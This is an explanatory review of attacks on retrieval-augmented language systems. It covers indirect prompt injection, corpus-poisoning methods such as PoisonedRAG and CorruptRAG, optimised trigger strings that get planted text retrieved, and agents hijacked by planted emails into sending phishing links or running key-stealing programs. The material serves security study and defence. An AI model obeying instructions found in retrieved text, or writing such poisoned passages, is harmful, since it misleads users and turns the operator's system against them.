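# Prompt injection, corpus poisoning, coordinated retrieval and competing attackers in retrieval-augmented language systems

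## How does a retrieval-augmented system use outside text, and where can an attacker act?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages relevant to a question from a collection of documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Web search tools that write answers work this way, as do many company help desks and coding assistants. RAG gives the model access to text that is private or newer than its training data, but it also lets anyone who can write some of that text try to influence the answers. An attacker may hide an instruction in a document, plant a false statement that passes for evidence, or plant several documents that work only when the system fetches them together. When two attackers want different answers to the same question, their attacks interfere with each other.

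### From documents to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) set out the basic design. A retriever searches a collection of passages, called the corpus, and returns those that score highest against a query. A language model, called the reader, then writes the answer from the query and those passages.

Suppose a shop runs a help assistant, and a customer asks it how long buyers have to return a product. The shop has already gathered a corpus of policy pages, product descriptions and customer forum posts, and software has split these documents into short passages, often called chunks. The Wikipedia corpus used for the experiments in *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), for example, holds about 2.68 million passages of roughly 100 words each. An embedding model has turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 in one common model)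 that works like a set of coordinates. Passages with similar meanings get similar coordinates. When the customer's question arrives, the system embeds it too.

The retriever can now compare the question $q$ with each passage $p$ by arithmetic. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$s(q,p)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(p)\rVert},$$

where $E$ stands for the embedding. The score lies between −1 and 1, and it is high when the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. (The 2020 system used the numerator alone. For embeddings of length one the two measures agree.) From the corpus $C$ the retriever then returns

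$$R_k(q;C)=\text{the } k \text{ passages } p\in C \text{ with the highest } s(q,p).$$

The number $k$ is small, often 5 or 10, and each of the $k$ places in the reader's context is a retrieval slot. The $k$-th highest score is the entry bar for that question. Leaving ties aside, a new passage gets in only if it scores higher. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) gives an entry bar of about 0.68 for $k=10$ in a corpus of 100,000 documents. That figure is specific to the paper's embedding model and documents, and other models spread their scores differently.

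The shop's assistant retrieves the $k=5$ highest-scoring passages. Five honest passages contain the correct period, 30 days, and score 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71, so the entry bar is 0.71. If somebody plants a passage with a false period of 7 days and it scores 0.69, it has no effect on this question. If it scores 0.77, it takes the third slot and pushes out the honest passage at 0.71. The reader then receives four honest passages and one false one, and the entry bar for another passage rises to 0.74.

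The score a planted passage must beat depends only on the passages that best match the question. The shop could add a million passages about shoe care without changing that score for an unrelated question, so Pathak and Sharma argue that an attacker's workload does not grow with the size of the corpus. A larger $k$ lowers the score, because the planted passage then has to beat only the sixth-best or tenth-best match. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) found that a larger $k$ generally let more planted text through, but the effect on the answers depended on the retriever and on how much good evidence in the dataset competed with the planted text.

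Many systems add a reranker, a second and slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the candidates before the final cut. A planted passage must then rank well at both stages. How much this hinders attackers is not settled. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack, on a system with only a retriever and a reader, where it produced the attacker's answer for 88.20% of questions with GPT-4o as reader. With chunking and reranking in place, the figure was 13.25%. Chunking had scattered the text that made a planted document relevant, and rerankers rank passages more highly when they answer the question on their own. But an attack that the same team designed with both stages in mind still reached 92.19%, so the drop mostly reflects how poorly older attacks fit newer systems and does not establish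 that reranking is a defence. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) found a much smaller effect from swapping in a reranking-type model. Among questions for which planted text got through, success fell from 55.8% to 47.0%. The planted passages in that study were short and written like encyclopedia entries, the kind of text that rerankers rank highly.

Finally, the system assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the question and the selected passages, and the reader writes the answer. The reader has no access to the rest of the corpus. If 10,000 documents give the right period but five false ones fill the slots, the reader receives only the five false ones.

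### Where an attacker can act

The query is the first place an attacker can act. The attacker may be the user, or may control something that adds text to the user's question before it reaches the system. The retriever uses the query to search and the reader model uses it as the task, so changing it can alter both which passages are retrieved and what the model does with them. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) exploits this by altering the query and planting passages at the same time.

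Write access to the corpus is often easier to get. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news, hostile websites and insiders with access to a company's files; Pathak and Sharma add forums, user uploads and customer-support tickets. In the shop's case, a forum account would be enough. Research has concentrated on attacks on the corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by where the attack begins, and in 42 of them it begins with the corpus.

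An attack on the ranking tampers with the scores used to select passages, for instance through a retriever with a hidden trigger that makes a certain word in the query bring up the attacker's passages. This requires a compromised component in the victim's system, and so much more access than a forum account provides.

The last point where an attacker can act is the assembled context, where the retrieved text sits in the same prompt as the shop's own instructions. An outsider can seldom type into that prompt directly. Text gets there through the corpus and the ranking, or because the user asks the system to open a particular page or message, in which case the text doesn't have to compete for a slot. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, object that earlier experiments bypass this competition. If the user asks about the "latest email" and that email is the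 malicious one, they argue, the test shows what happens after retrieval but not whether the email would have been retrieved.

### The two tests for a planted document

A document planted in the corpus has to get into the top $k$, and then it has to change the output. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Retrieval comes first, so the model never sees a passage outside the top $k$. Even a retrieved passage may not change the output, because the model may rely instead on the legitimate passages beside it or on what it learned in training. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) makes the same point about coding assistants, where the model may ignore, repair or avoid the flaw in a planted code example after it is retrieved.

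A planted text must be retrieved and must then influence the model's answer, and these two conditions can conflict. Zou and colleagues give the extreme case of a planted text that only repeats the question. It gets the highest possible retrieval score but contains no answer, so it takes up a slot and may not change the model's answer. The opposite extreme is a text that would strongly affect the model but resembles no question. Chang and colleagues tested malicious text that had not been adapted for retrieval on 11 standard search collections, using ordinary queries and $k=5$, and the retrievers never returned it.

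Korn got a seemingly contradictory result with passages that were also not optimised for retrieval. He had a language model write one plain false passage per question, and the retriever returned it for about 61.5% of questions at $k=10$. The difference is probably due to subject matter. Korn's passages were about the question and in the style of the reference documents, whereas Chang and colleagues were trying to deliver arbitrary instructions, and an order to run a program has little in common with a question about travel expenses. False evidence tends to be on topic already, but an attacker has to make an arbitrary instruction relevant to the question.

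What the attacker knows about the system affects both tests. An attacker with white-box access to a component knows its parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. With white-box access to the retriever, an attacker can calculate a passage's score before planting it. The attacker still can't tell from this what score the passage needs to be retrieved, because that depends on honest passages the attacker may never have seen. The attacker in Chang and colleagues' work cannot read the corpus, so it aims for the highest score it can get.

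"Black-box" means different levels of access in different papers, so results with that label need checking. In Chang and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker can send text to the embedding model and see the resulting embeddings. In Zou and colleagues' setting, the attacker can neither see the retriever's parameters nor query it, which is no access at all by the definition above. Zou and colleagues still reported that the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of target questions on Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, after they planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones. Hiding the retriever from attackers therefore evidently gives little protection. The figure is less informative about the second test because, as Korn points out, the five planted texts can fill all five slots and leave the reader with no clean passage to weigh against them.

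### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the system produces the attacker's chosen result. It runs the two tests together. To separate them, Li and colleagues count the slots that planted passages hold for a query, $m_k(q)$, which they call poison occupancy, and treat a query as exposed when $m_k(q)\ge 1$. Exposure-conditional ASR counts only exposed queries. For a set of target queries $Q$,

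$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{successes in } Q}{|Q|},\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{exp}}=\frac{\text{successes among exposed queries}}{\text{number of exposed queries}}.$$

Suppose the attacker on the shop's forum plants one passage, and a tester asks the assistant 100 differently worded questions about returns. The passage reaches the top five for 10 of them, and the assistant answers "7 days" to 9 of those 10. ASR is 9%, and exposure-conditional ASR is 90%. A second passage, with different wording, reaches the top five for 90 questions and changes 27 answers, so its ASR is 27% and its exposure-conditional ASR is 30%. By ASR alone, the second passage is three times as dangerous. But the first almost always works once it is retrieved, and is limited only by how rarely that happens. A rewording that reached the top five for more questions would make it by far the greater threat.

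Published figures show the same split. In the table, exposure is the share of questions for which at least one planted passage reached the reader.

| Experiment on Natural Questions | Exposure | ASR | Exposure-conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: three planted passages put straight among the candidates, $k=5$ | 94.1% | 54.7% | 57.6% |
| Li and colleagues: planted passages indexed in the corpus, $k=5$ | 76.6% | about 39% | 51.3% |
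| Korn: one plain false passage, $k=10$, standard RAG | about 61.5% | 32.8% | 52.1% |
| Korn: one plain false passage, agentic RAG | about 61.5% | 11.4% | 17.1% |
| Korn: one passage written to discredit honest sources, $k=10$, standard RAG | about 100% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

The 39% is exposure multiplied by conditional ASR, and it leaves out any successes on unexposed questions. When Li and colleagues made their passages compete in the corpus from the start, fewer were retrieved, but those that were retrieved were nearly as effective as before. In Korn's two rows for the plain passage, by contrast, exposure is the same, and the results differ because of what the system does with the passage. An agentic system, in which the model decides when and what to search, can search again for corroboration.

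Some answers counted as attack successes would have occurred without the attack. Li and colleagues' reader gave the attacker's answer to 6.4% of questions when the context contained no planted passage. *ToxicRAG* (2026) excludes such cases by counting a success only if the system did not give the target answer before the poisoning.

The larger difficulty is that papers define "success" differently. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same 100 answers from an undefended system in two ways. A string search for the attacker's answer found 60 successes. A language model judging whether each answer endorsed the false claim or only mentioned it found 35 and was uncertain about 9 more. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) uses ASR to measure retrieval alone, so a planted passage in the top $k$ counts as a success regardless of how the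 language model would have used it. Two papers can therefore both report 60% but have measured different things. Conditional figures, which *PURPOSE* (2026) also reports, remove differences in retrieval but not in how answers are scored.

### The four threats

- Prompt injection is the placing of instructions in a model's input, either directly, through the user's query or prompt, or indirectly, through outside content that the system reads.
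- Corpus poisoning is the planting or altering of documents in the corpus so that the retriever returns them and they change the output.
- Coordinated retrieval is an attack whose effect depends on the retriever returning two or more of the attacker's documents for the same query or task.
- Competing attackers, the case that *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines, are independent attackers who target the same query with conflicting aims.

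## What is prompt injection, and what changes when the instruction arrives in a retrieved document?

In a prompt injection attack, somebody places an instruction in a language model's input, and the model follows it even though the people running the system never meant it to. If a sentence planted in the shop's documents falsely gives the returns period as 7 days, the help assistant may repeat it, but the assistant is still answering from the documents, as the shop intended. A planted instruction to send every customer to an outside website to "confirm" the return gives the assistant a different task.

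### One sequence of tokens

The shop's developers think of the prompt as having separate parts: the standing instructions $I$, the customer's question $q$ and the retrieved passages $p_1$ to $p_k$. Software joins these parts into one text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes

$$P(\text{next token}\mid I \,\Vert\, q \,\Vert\, p_1 \,\Vert\, \dots \,\Vert\, p_k),$$

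where $\Vert$ joins two texts end to end. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Tokens from a forum post go into the calculation in the same way as tokens from the shop's instructions, and either can change what comes next.

Developers can put a label before the passages marking them as reference material, and they can train a model to follow such labels. But the label is more text in the same sequence, and the model's learned tendency to follow it can fail. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the model resolves conflicting instructions through "learned heuristics rather than hard constraints".

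Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers have largely solved. An attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine never runs the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the same fix isn't available for prompt injection because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and other text.

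David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there may never be a complete fix. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and the technology is still changing. His advice applies whether or not he is right. Developers should limit what the system can do, on the assumption that some injected instructions will get through.

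### From the user's message to somebody else's document

In the early experiments, the attacker was the user. Many applications built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 consisted of a short instruction, such as a request to correct the grammar of a text, followed by the user's text. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied what happened when that text contained an instruction of its own. It examined goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the application print text the attacker has chosen, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes the application reveal its hidden instructions.

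Perez and Ribeiro tried simple handwritten inputs on 35 application prompts taken from OpenAI's page of examples. Goal hijacking succeeded in 58.6% of attempts and prompt leaking in 23.6%. These figures describe GPT-3 and are of historical interest only, apart from the difference between versions of the model. Hijacking worked in 13.8% of attempts on the weakest version they tried and in 58.6% on the most capable. A plausible reason is that training a model to follow instructions well also makes it more likely to follow injected ones.

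In this direct form of the attack, the victim is usually the company that runs the application. The attacker learns the application's hidden instructions or gets it to do something it shouldn't, and sees the result in their own session. The attack affects other users only if the application shares data or acts on their behalf.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, an outsider rather than the user writes the malicious instruction, placing it in a web page, an email or a file that the user's own system reads. The attacker needs no account with the system and may never see its output. The victim is a user who asked an innocent question. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve it.

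One planted document in a RAG chatbot can affect every user whose query retrieves it, as Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. A filter that checks only what users type will miss the planted instruction, because the users' own messages are harmless.

An injection can enter through the user's own message and still have the user as its victim. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that adds a hidden prompt to text a visitor copies and then pastes into a chatbot. They list this as a way to deliver an indirect injection, although its route is direct because the user submits the prompt.

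Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect attack on small applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. In one Bing Chat session, the tester asked about the next day's weather. Following a planted instruction, the chatbot then asked about the tester's job and later used the tester's name to make a link more persuasive. The instruction specified the goal but not how to persuade the tester. In a simulated mail program, the model forwarded the malicious message to the user's contacts. In another simulation, it saved part of the instruction in its long-term memory. After a reset, the user asked the model to read its notes, and the instruction took effect again.

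They also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but acted on the same prompts when they arrived in a web page. Instructions hidden in code comments influenced the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, but the effect weakened considerably inside larger programs.

These demonstrations establish that a model may act on an order it reads. They don't establish that a search would have brought the order to the model. The simulated applications returned content that the researchers had prepared. For Bing Chat, the researchers put their orders in local pages open in the browser beside the chatbot, so that they wouldn't have to publish malicious pages for the search engine to find. That was a responsible choice, but it left out retrieval. (Other people have since published such pages: Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the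 Wild*, found instructions aimed at language models on live websites.)

### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model past its own safety training. Willison (2024), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. As quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he reserves "injection" for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines injection as overriding a developer's instructions, whereas jailbreaking can happen when there are none.

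Someone who persuades a general chatbot to write a threat has jailbroken it. A customer who gets the shop's assistant to print its confidential discount rules has used direct injection, which need not break any safety rule. A forum post is an indirect injection if the assistant retrieves it and it tells the assistant to send customers to an outside website. The post may be politely worded, and assistants often recommend websites. The instruction is harmful because of who wrote it and where the link leads, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection against it.

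The security company Pillar Security notes in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two widely used catalogues of threats, the 2025 OWASP list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. An attacker can also combine the two, as Greshake and colleagues did when they put jailbreaking language inside an injected text to make Bing Chat give false summaries of search results. For a retrieval system, the narrower definition of prompt injection, which excludes jailbreaking, is more useful because it focuses on where the text came from and who was able to write it.

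### Getting the order into a slot

An instruction in a web page or forum post has no effect until the system retrieves and reads it. Many experiments after Greshake and colleagues' bypassed this step. Chang and colleagues (January 2026, then USENIX Security) describe three common shortcuts: asking about the "latest email" when that email is the malicious one, using a corpus whose only malicious text is certain to be retrieved, and assuming that the user's question contains special words chosen by the attacker.

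Chang and colleagues tested retrieval itself on 11 public search collections, ranging from about 26,000 scientific documents to 8.8 million web passages. They drew 100 questions from each collection and added one malicious text to it for every question. They counted a test as a success if the malicious text was among the top five results.

Malicious text with no special preparation was never retrieved. In the shop example, suppose the attacker posts the instruction about the outside website on the shop's forum without mentioning returns. The post scores 0.40 against the question "How long do I have to return a product?", below the 0.71 needed for retrieval, so the reader model never receives it.

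Chang and colleagues solve the attacker's problem by dividing the text into two parts. What they call the trigger fragment serves only to raise the similarity score, while the attack fragment contains the order. If the shop's attacker puts the same order inside a passage about returns, the whole passage might score 0.78. It would then take the third slot, behind the legitimate passages at 0.82 and 0.79, and push out the one at 0.71, so the reader would receive the order.

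A person could write such a passage by hand, but Chang and colleagues had a program search for a short string of tokens that raised the score, even if the string made no sense to a human reader. The search cost as little as $0.21 per target question with a commercial embedding model. When they attached a string made for one instruction to other, unrelated instructions, it raised the score in every case, sometimes from about −0.1 to as high as 0.76. An attacker who has found a good string for a question can therefore change the instruction later without repeating the search.

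The abstract reports near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models. This is broadly right, although the experiments did not test every combination. They tested the 11 benchmarks with one embedding model, and the 8 models on one benchmark, a set of financial questions called FiQA. On FiQA, seven of the eight models returned the malicious text for every question, and OpenAI's did so for 90%. Strings of ten tokens or fewer gave near-perfect retrieval on seven of the 11 benchmarks. MS MARCO, which consists of web passages, and ArguAna, which consists of arguments, were harder. On these two, the attack needed longer strings and typically achieved above 80% retrieval.

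A cruder method is to copy the user's question into the malicious text. This worked only about 20% of the time on ArguAna, but much more often in some of the email tests described below.

### Corpus competition

To explain why some collections were harder to attack, Chang and colleagues measured what they call corpus competition. For a question $q$ and a clean corpus $C$, this is

$$c_k(q)=\text{the } k\text{-th highest } s(q,p) \text{ among the honest passages } p\in C.$$

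It is the entry bar before anyone has planted anything. Competition is high when at least $k$ honest passages closely match the question.

NFCorpus, a medical collection, had an average competition level of about 0.64, and the attack never failed on it. On MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. The MS MARCO comparison is more informative because only the question varies, while the collection and embedding model stay the same. However, 0.82 isn't a safety threshold, because it depends on the embedding model and a better-written planted text might score higher.

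Chang and colleagues found no relation between the size of a collection and the attack's success. FEVER, a fact-checking collection with 5.4 million documents, was as easy to attack as NFCorpus, with 36,000. ArguAna, one of the two collections that were hard to attack, has only 87,000. This agrees with Pathak and Sharma's argument that an attacker's workload doesn't grow with the corpus. Size can still matter indirectly, since a larger corpus may contain more passages on a question's subject.

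Another reason ArguAna is hard may be the length of its queries. They are whole arguments averaging 193 words, compared with 3 to 18 words in the other collections, and a short string probably can't capture the content of such a long query.

Suppose the shop's staff publish three more good passages about returns, each scoring 0.80. The top five honest scores become 0.82, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, so the malicious passage, at 0.78, is no longer retrieved. This protects only the questions that those passages answer. If a customer asks whether an engraved gift can be returned, and only one honest page mentions engraving, the fifth-best honest passage may score 0.60. An attacker who writes about engraved gifts then has a much lower score to beat. Obscure questions are therefore easier to attack, even in a corpus that covers common questions very well.

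### What the model does with the order

Once the malicious text had reached the top five, Chang and colleagues measured whether the model obeyed it. They began with ordinary RAG and an order to answer "Yes" to every question, and tested open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. Success rates ranged from 10% to 100% across the pairs of model and collection, with a simple average of about 65%. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that nearly any model can be "reliably hijacked" at this point. Some attacks failed because the malicious text wasn't retrieved, especially on MS MARCO, but many must have failed for other reasons, because the same attack had near-perfect retrieval on most collections. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be easier to hijack, and larger models were no safer.

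They then turned to agents, systems in which a model can search, send mail and run programs as well as write answers. The corpus was a real employee's mailbox from Enron, the American energy company whose emails became public. The researchers generated ten questions the employee might ask, such as how an approval process works, planted one malicious email for each, and ran every test five times. The table gives the results for GPT-4o with the version of the attack that scored best on similarity, which combined the searched-for string with a copy of the question.

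| What the planted email ordered | System | Email reached the top five | Order carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | One agent | 100% | 16% |
| Put a phishing link in outgoing mail | One agent | 100% | 84% |
| Copy the order itself into outgoing mail | One agent | 100% | 18% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | One agent | 98% | 98% |
| Run a program that steals login keys | One agent | 100% | 2% |
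| Run a program that steals login keys | Several agents | 100% | 80% |

Retrieval was nearly perfect in every row, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 2% to 98%. The requested action and the way the system divides its work can therefore matter as much as whether the malicious instruction is retrieved. GPT-4o readily sent emails, a normal task for a mail assistant, but when working alone it almost never ran the suspicious program.

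The last row is the paper's best-known result. The abstract reports it as "over 80%", while the full results give 80% with a standard deviation of 7 points. In this system, a coordinating agent passed jobs to other agents, including one that read the mail and one that ran programs. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the program saw only a request from a teammate it trusted, not the malicious email or the user's question. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The weaker GPT-4o-mini reached only 36% in the same setting, which they attribute to its following instructions less consistently.

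Better retrieval doesn't explain the 80%, either. An email that simply copied the user's question also reached the top five every time in this test, and the program ran in 56% of trials. When the researchers placed the instruction directly in the model's context, without retrieval, the program ran in 58%. Chang and colleagues think that a closer match to the question also makes the model more likely to act on the text. The test used ten questions, and the 58% had a standard deviation of 18 points, so the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

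Elsewhere, the searched-for string did help the malicious text get retrieved. Agents often rewrite the user's question before they search, so a copy of the original wording may no longer match the query. When the injected instruction was to spread by email, a copied question got the malicious message into GPT-4o's top five results in only 56% of cases, while the string did so every time.

### How far the results reach

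Each malicious text in these experiments targeted a question chosen in advance. The near-100% figure is the chance of retrieval for that question and is a poor guide to the share of all customers' questions that would retrieve the text. The texts could still be retrieved after some rewording. The agents' rewritten searches found the prepared emails, and when Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, retrieval fell by less than 10% on most collections. But their example of a paraphrase keeps the meaning and much of the vocabulary. A passage aimed at "How long do I have to return a product?" might well not be retrieved when a customer writes "These shoes don't fit, what now?"

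The attacker also needs to know, or guess, which embedding model the system uses. On FiQA, strings made with any of the other seven models reached the top five of OpenAI's model for at most 30% of questions. Strings made with OpenAI's model did better against the other models, and reached the top five for an average of 74% of questions across all eight. The result for each pair of models is a multiple of 10%, so it probably rests on only about ten questions. The results show that the choice of model matters, but small differences between models mean little.

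Chang and colleagues tested their attack only on systems that search by embedding. They did not test it against a reranker, hybrid search (which combines embeddings with keyword matching), or a deployed product. Chunking and reranking sharply weakened an older attack in Nie and colleagues' tests, so they might weaken this one too, at least until an attacker designs for those stages.

The results are also limited by the age of the readers tested. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the open models are all older than the leading models of late 2026. A newer model may ignore more of the instructions it reads, but it may also have access to more tools and so do more damage when it follows one. An 80% success rate on GPT-4o doesn't show which effect is larger. The retrieval results for ordinary RAG don't depend on the reader, because the retriever picks the passages before the reader sees anything. Upgrading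 the reader while keeping the old embedding model would leave the system just as likely to retrieve the malicious post.

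## How can planted documents mislead a model without giving it orders?

A planted document can mislead a model just by stating something false. The model answers from the retrieved passages, as its developers intended, and a filter that looks for instructions may miss the document because it contains none.

Suppose a customer wants to return year-old shoes and writes on the shop's forum that buyers have 365 days to return a product. The post scores 0.80 against the question "How long do I have to return a product?" It ranks second, behind the accurate passage at 0.82, and pushes the one at 0.71 out of the top five. The reader now has four passages that give 30 days and one that gives 365. The post doesn't address the model, and it would be a good answer if the number were right.

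### Text that ranks for almost any question

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied only the retrieval half of the problem. They wanted a single passage to rank highly for many questions, including questions the attacker had never seen. Starting from a set $Q$ of training questions, a program altered the tokens of a passage $a$ to raise its average similarity to all of them:

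$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(a).$$

This average equals the similarity between the passage and the average question embedding, so the passage doesn't have to match any one question closely. To make several passages, the team grouped similar questions and made one passage for each group.

The attack's success depended heavily on the retriever. With Contriever, which was trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, a single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of new questions from Natural Questions. When ten were planted, at least one reached the top 20 for 98.1%. DPR, which was trained on labelled pairs, was much more resistant. One passage had almost no effect, and 50 passages succeeded for only 18.8% of questions. With 500 passages, still less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half the questions for every single-embedding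 retriever tested.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the method assumes access to a complete set of training queries, but these don't have to come from the system under attack. Fifty passages made from Natural Questions queries also reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the financial questions in FiQA. The attacker does need to know the retriever, because passages made for one model succeeded less than 0.5% of the time even on a closely related one. BM25, a standard keyword search method, never returned the passages.

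The resulting passages are mostly gibberish. Zhong and colleagues also tried starting each passage with the same conspiracy-theory sentence, and ten such passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions. People reading a list of search results would see that sentence, but a language model answering a question about phones would be unlikely to repeat it. When Zou and colleagues tried the method on a RAG system, the planted texts filled nearly every retrieval slot, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of questions.

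### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

PoisonedRAG gives up the wide reach of that attack in exchange for control over the answer. The attacker chooses a target question $q$ and a false answer $a^{*}$, then plants a set of texts $\Gamma$ in the corpus $C$. If $M(q,D)$ stands for the reader's answer to $q$ from the passages $D$, each planted text $p$ should satisfy

$$\text{retrieval: } p\in R_k(q;\,C\cup\Gamma),\qquad \text{generation: } M(q,\{p\})=a^{*}.$$

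The generation condition treats the planted text as the only passage in the context, a simplification made because the attacker can't see which legitimate passages will be retrieved with it. A text that misleads the model by itself is more likely to mislead it when other passages are present, but it may still fail.

Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one of about 30 words to make the false claim. When they had no access to the retriever, they used the target question itself as the first part. GPT-4 wrote the second part, usually within three attempts. One example reads like a short news item reporting that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI.

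On Natural Questions, both parts contributed. The question alone filled the slots but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false claims alone took about half the slots and succeeded for 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the false claims alone filled almost every slot and succeeded every time.

In the main experiment, the attacker planted five texts for each of 100 target questions per corpus. The retriever, Contriever, returned five texts per question ($k=5$), and the attacker had no access to it.

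| Corpus | Clean passages | Correct answers without the attack (PaLM 2) | Average slots held by planted texts | ASR with PaLM 2 | ASR with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 4.8 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 5.0 of 5 | 99% | 93% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | about 4.5 of 5 | 91% | 92% |

These results are the source of the paper's well-known figure of about 90%. Among 1,000 other questions from Natural Questions, a planted text was retrieved for only 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. So a shop that checked its assistant with a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

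### What the 90% measures

On HotpotQA, the reader model received almost nothing but planted passages, so it was reasonable for it to repeat the planted answer. The 99% result doesn't show what a model does when its sources disagree, as Korn's objection to the five-text design implies.

Zou and colleagues tested that separately by varying the number of planted texts among the five. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with five planted texts and 48% with one. Other teams have since got similar results with a single PoisonedRAG text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 52% to 69% across four GPT models, and *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports 48.2% with Llama 2 as reader. Korn's plain false passage did about as well once it was retrieved. About half is therefore a fair estimate of the success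 rate for one plain false text that has reached an older reader, and it's a better guide to the forum post than 97%.

Qian's experiment differed from the original in several other ways, including the corpus and the use of GPT-4 to judge whether an answer endorsed the false claim. The change in judging probably explains little of the drop. When Zou and colleagues checked their string search by hand, the attack's success rate for GPT-4 fell only from 97% to 92%. But with five planted texts, the model answering the question had hardly anything else to mention, so their check is weak evidence of how accurate string searches are when honest passages are present.

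Even the single-text figures may overstate the danger to the shop. In most of these tests the planted text had four clean passages beside it, but clean passages don't always contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini examine the top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions, and for most questions fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. The shop has four passages that all give 30 days, so more passages contradict its forum post than contradict a typical planted text in these experiments.

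More elaborate systems made the five-text attack less successful but did not stop it. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess retrieved passages before relying on them, still gave the attacker's answer to 77% and 78% of the target questions from Natural Questions. This is unsurprising, since the planted texts are relevant to the questions. An agent that could search repeatedly gave the attacker's answer to 72% of the Natural Questions targets and 52% of those from MS MARCO.

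### One passage that explains away the others

CorruptRAG, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, also targets one question at a time but plants only one text for it. They argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber passages with the correct answer. That claim is too strong given their own single-text results, but they are right that planting five texts for every question takes more work and leaves more planted texts to find.

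A CorruptRAG text mentions the correct answer, presents it as outdated and gives the false answer as the latest information. In the shop's case, the post would state that the period used to be 30 days and that many older pages still list that figure. The four honest passages then no longer count as evidence against the post, because it has already described their answer as out of date. Preferring the newer source is often sensible, since shops do change their policies.

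The difference in success was large. On Natural Questions, with one planted text per question and $k=5$, the results were as follows.

| Planted text | ASR across four GPT readers |
|---|---|
| Plain false claim (PoisonedRAG) | 52–69% |
| Explicit order to give the false answer | 67–85% |
| Claim that the correct answer is outdated (CorruptRAG) | 89–97% |

All three kinds of text reached the top five for at least 90% of questions, so most of the difference came from the reader model. Korn's passage written to discredit honest sources had a similar advantage over his plain one. The attacker has to know the correct answer to discredit it, but that is easy for most public facts.

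A second version rewrites the text as connected prose so that it can also affect the answers to related questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a text aimed at "What century do we live in?" The basic version left the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?" correct, and they designed the rewritten version to change that answer too. Rewritten texts succeeded for 85% to 95% of their original target questions.

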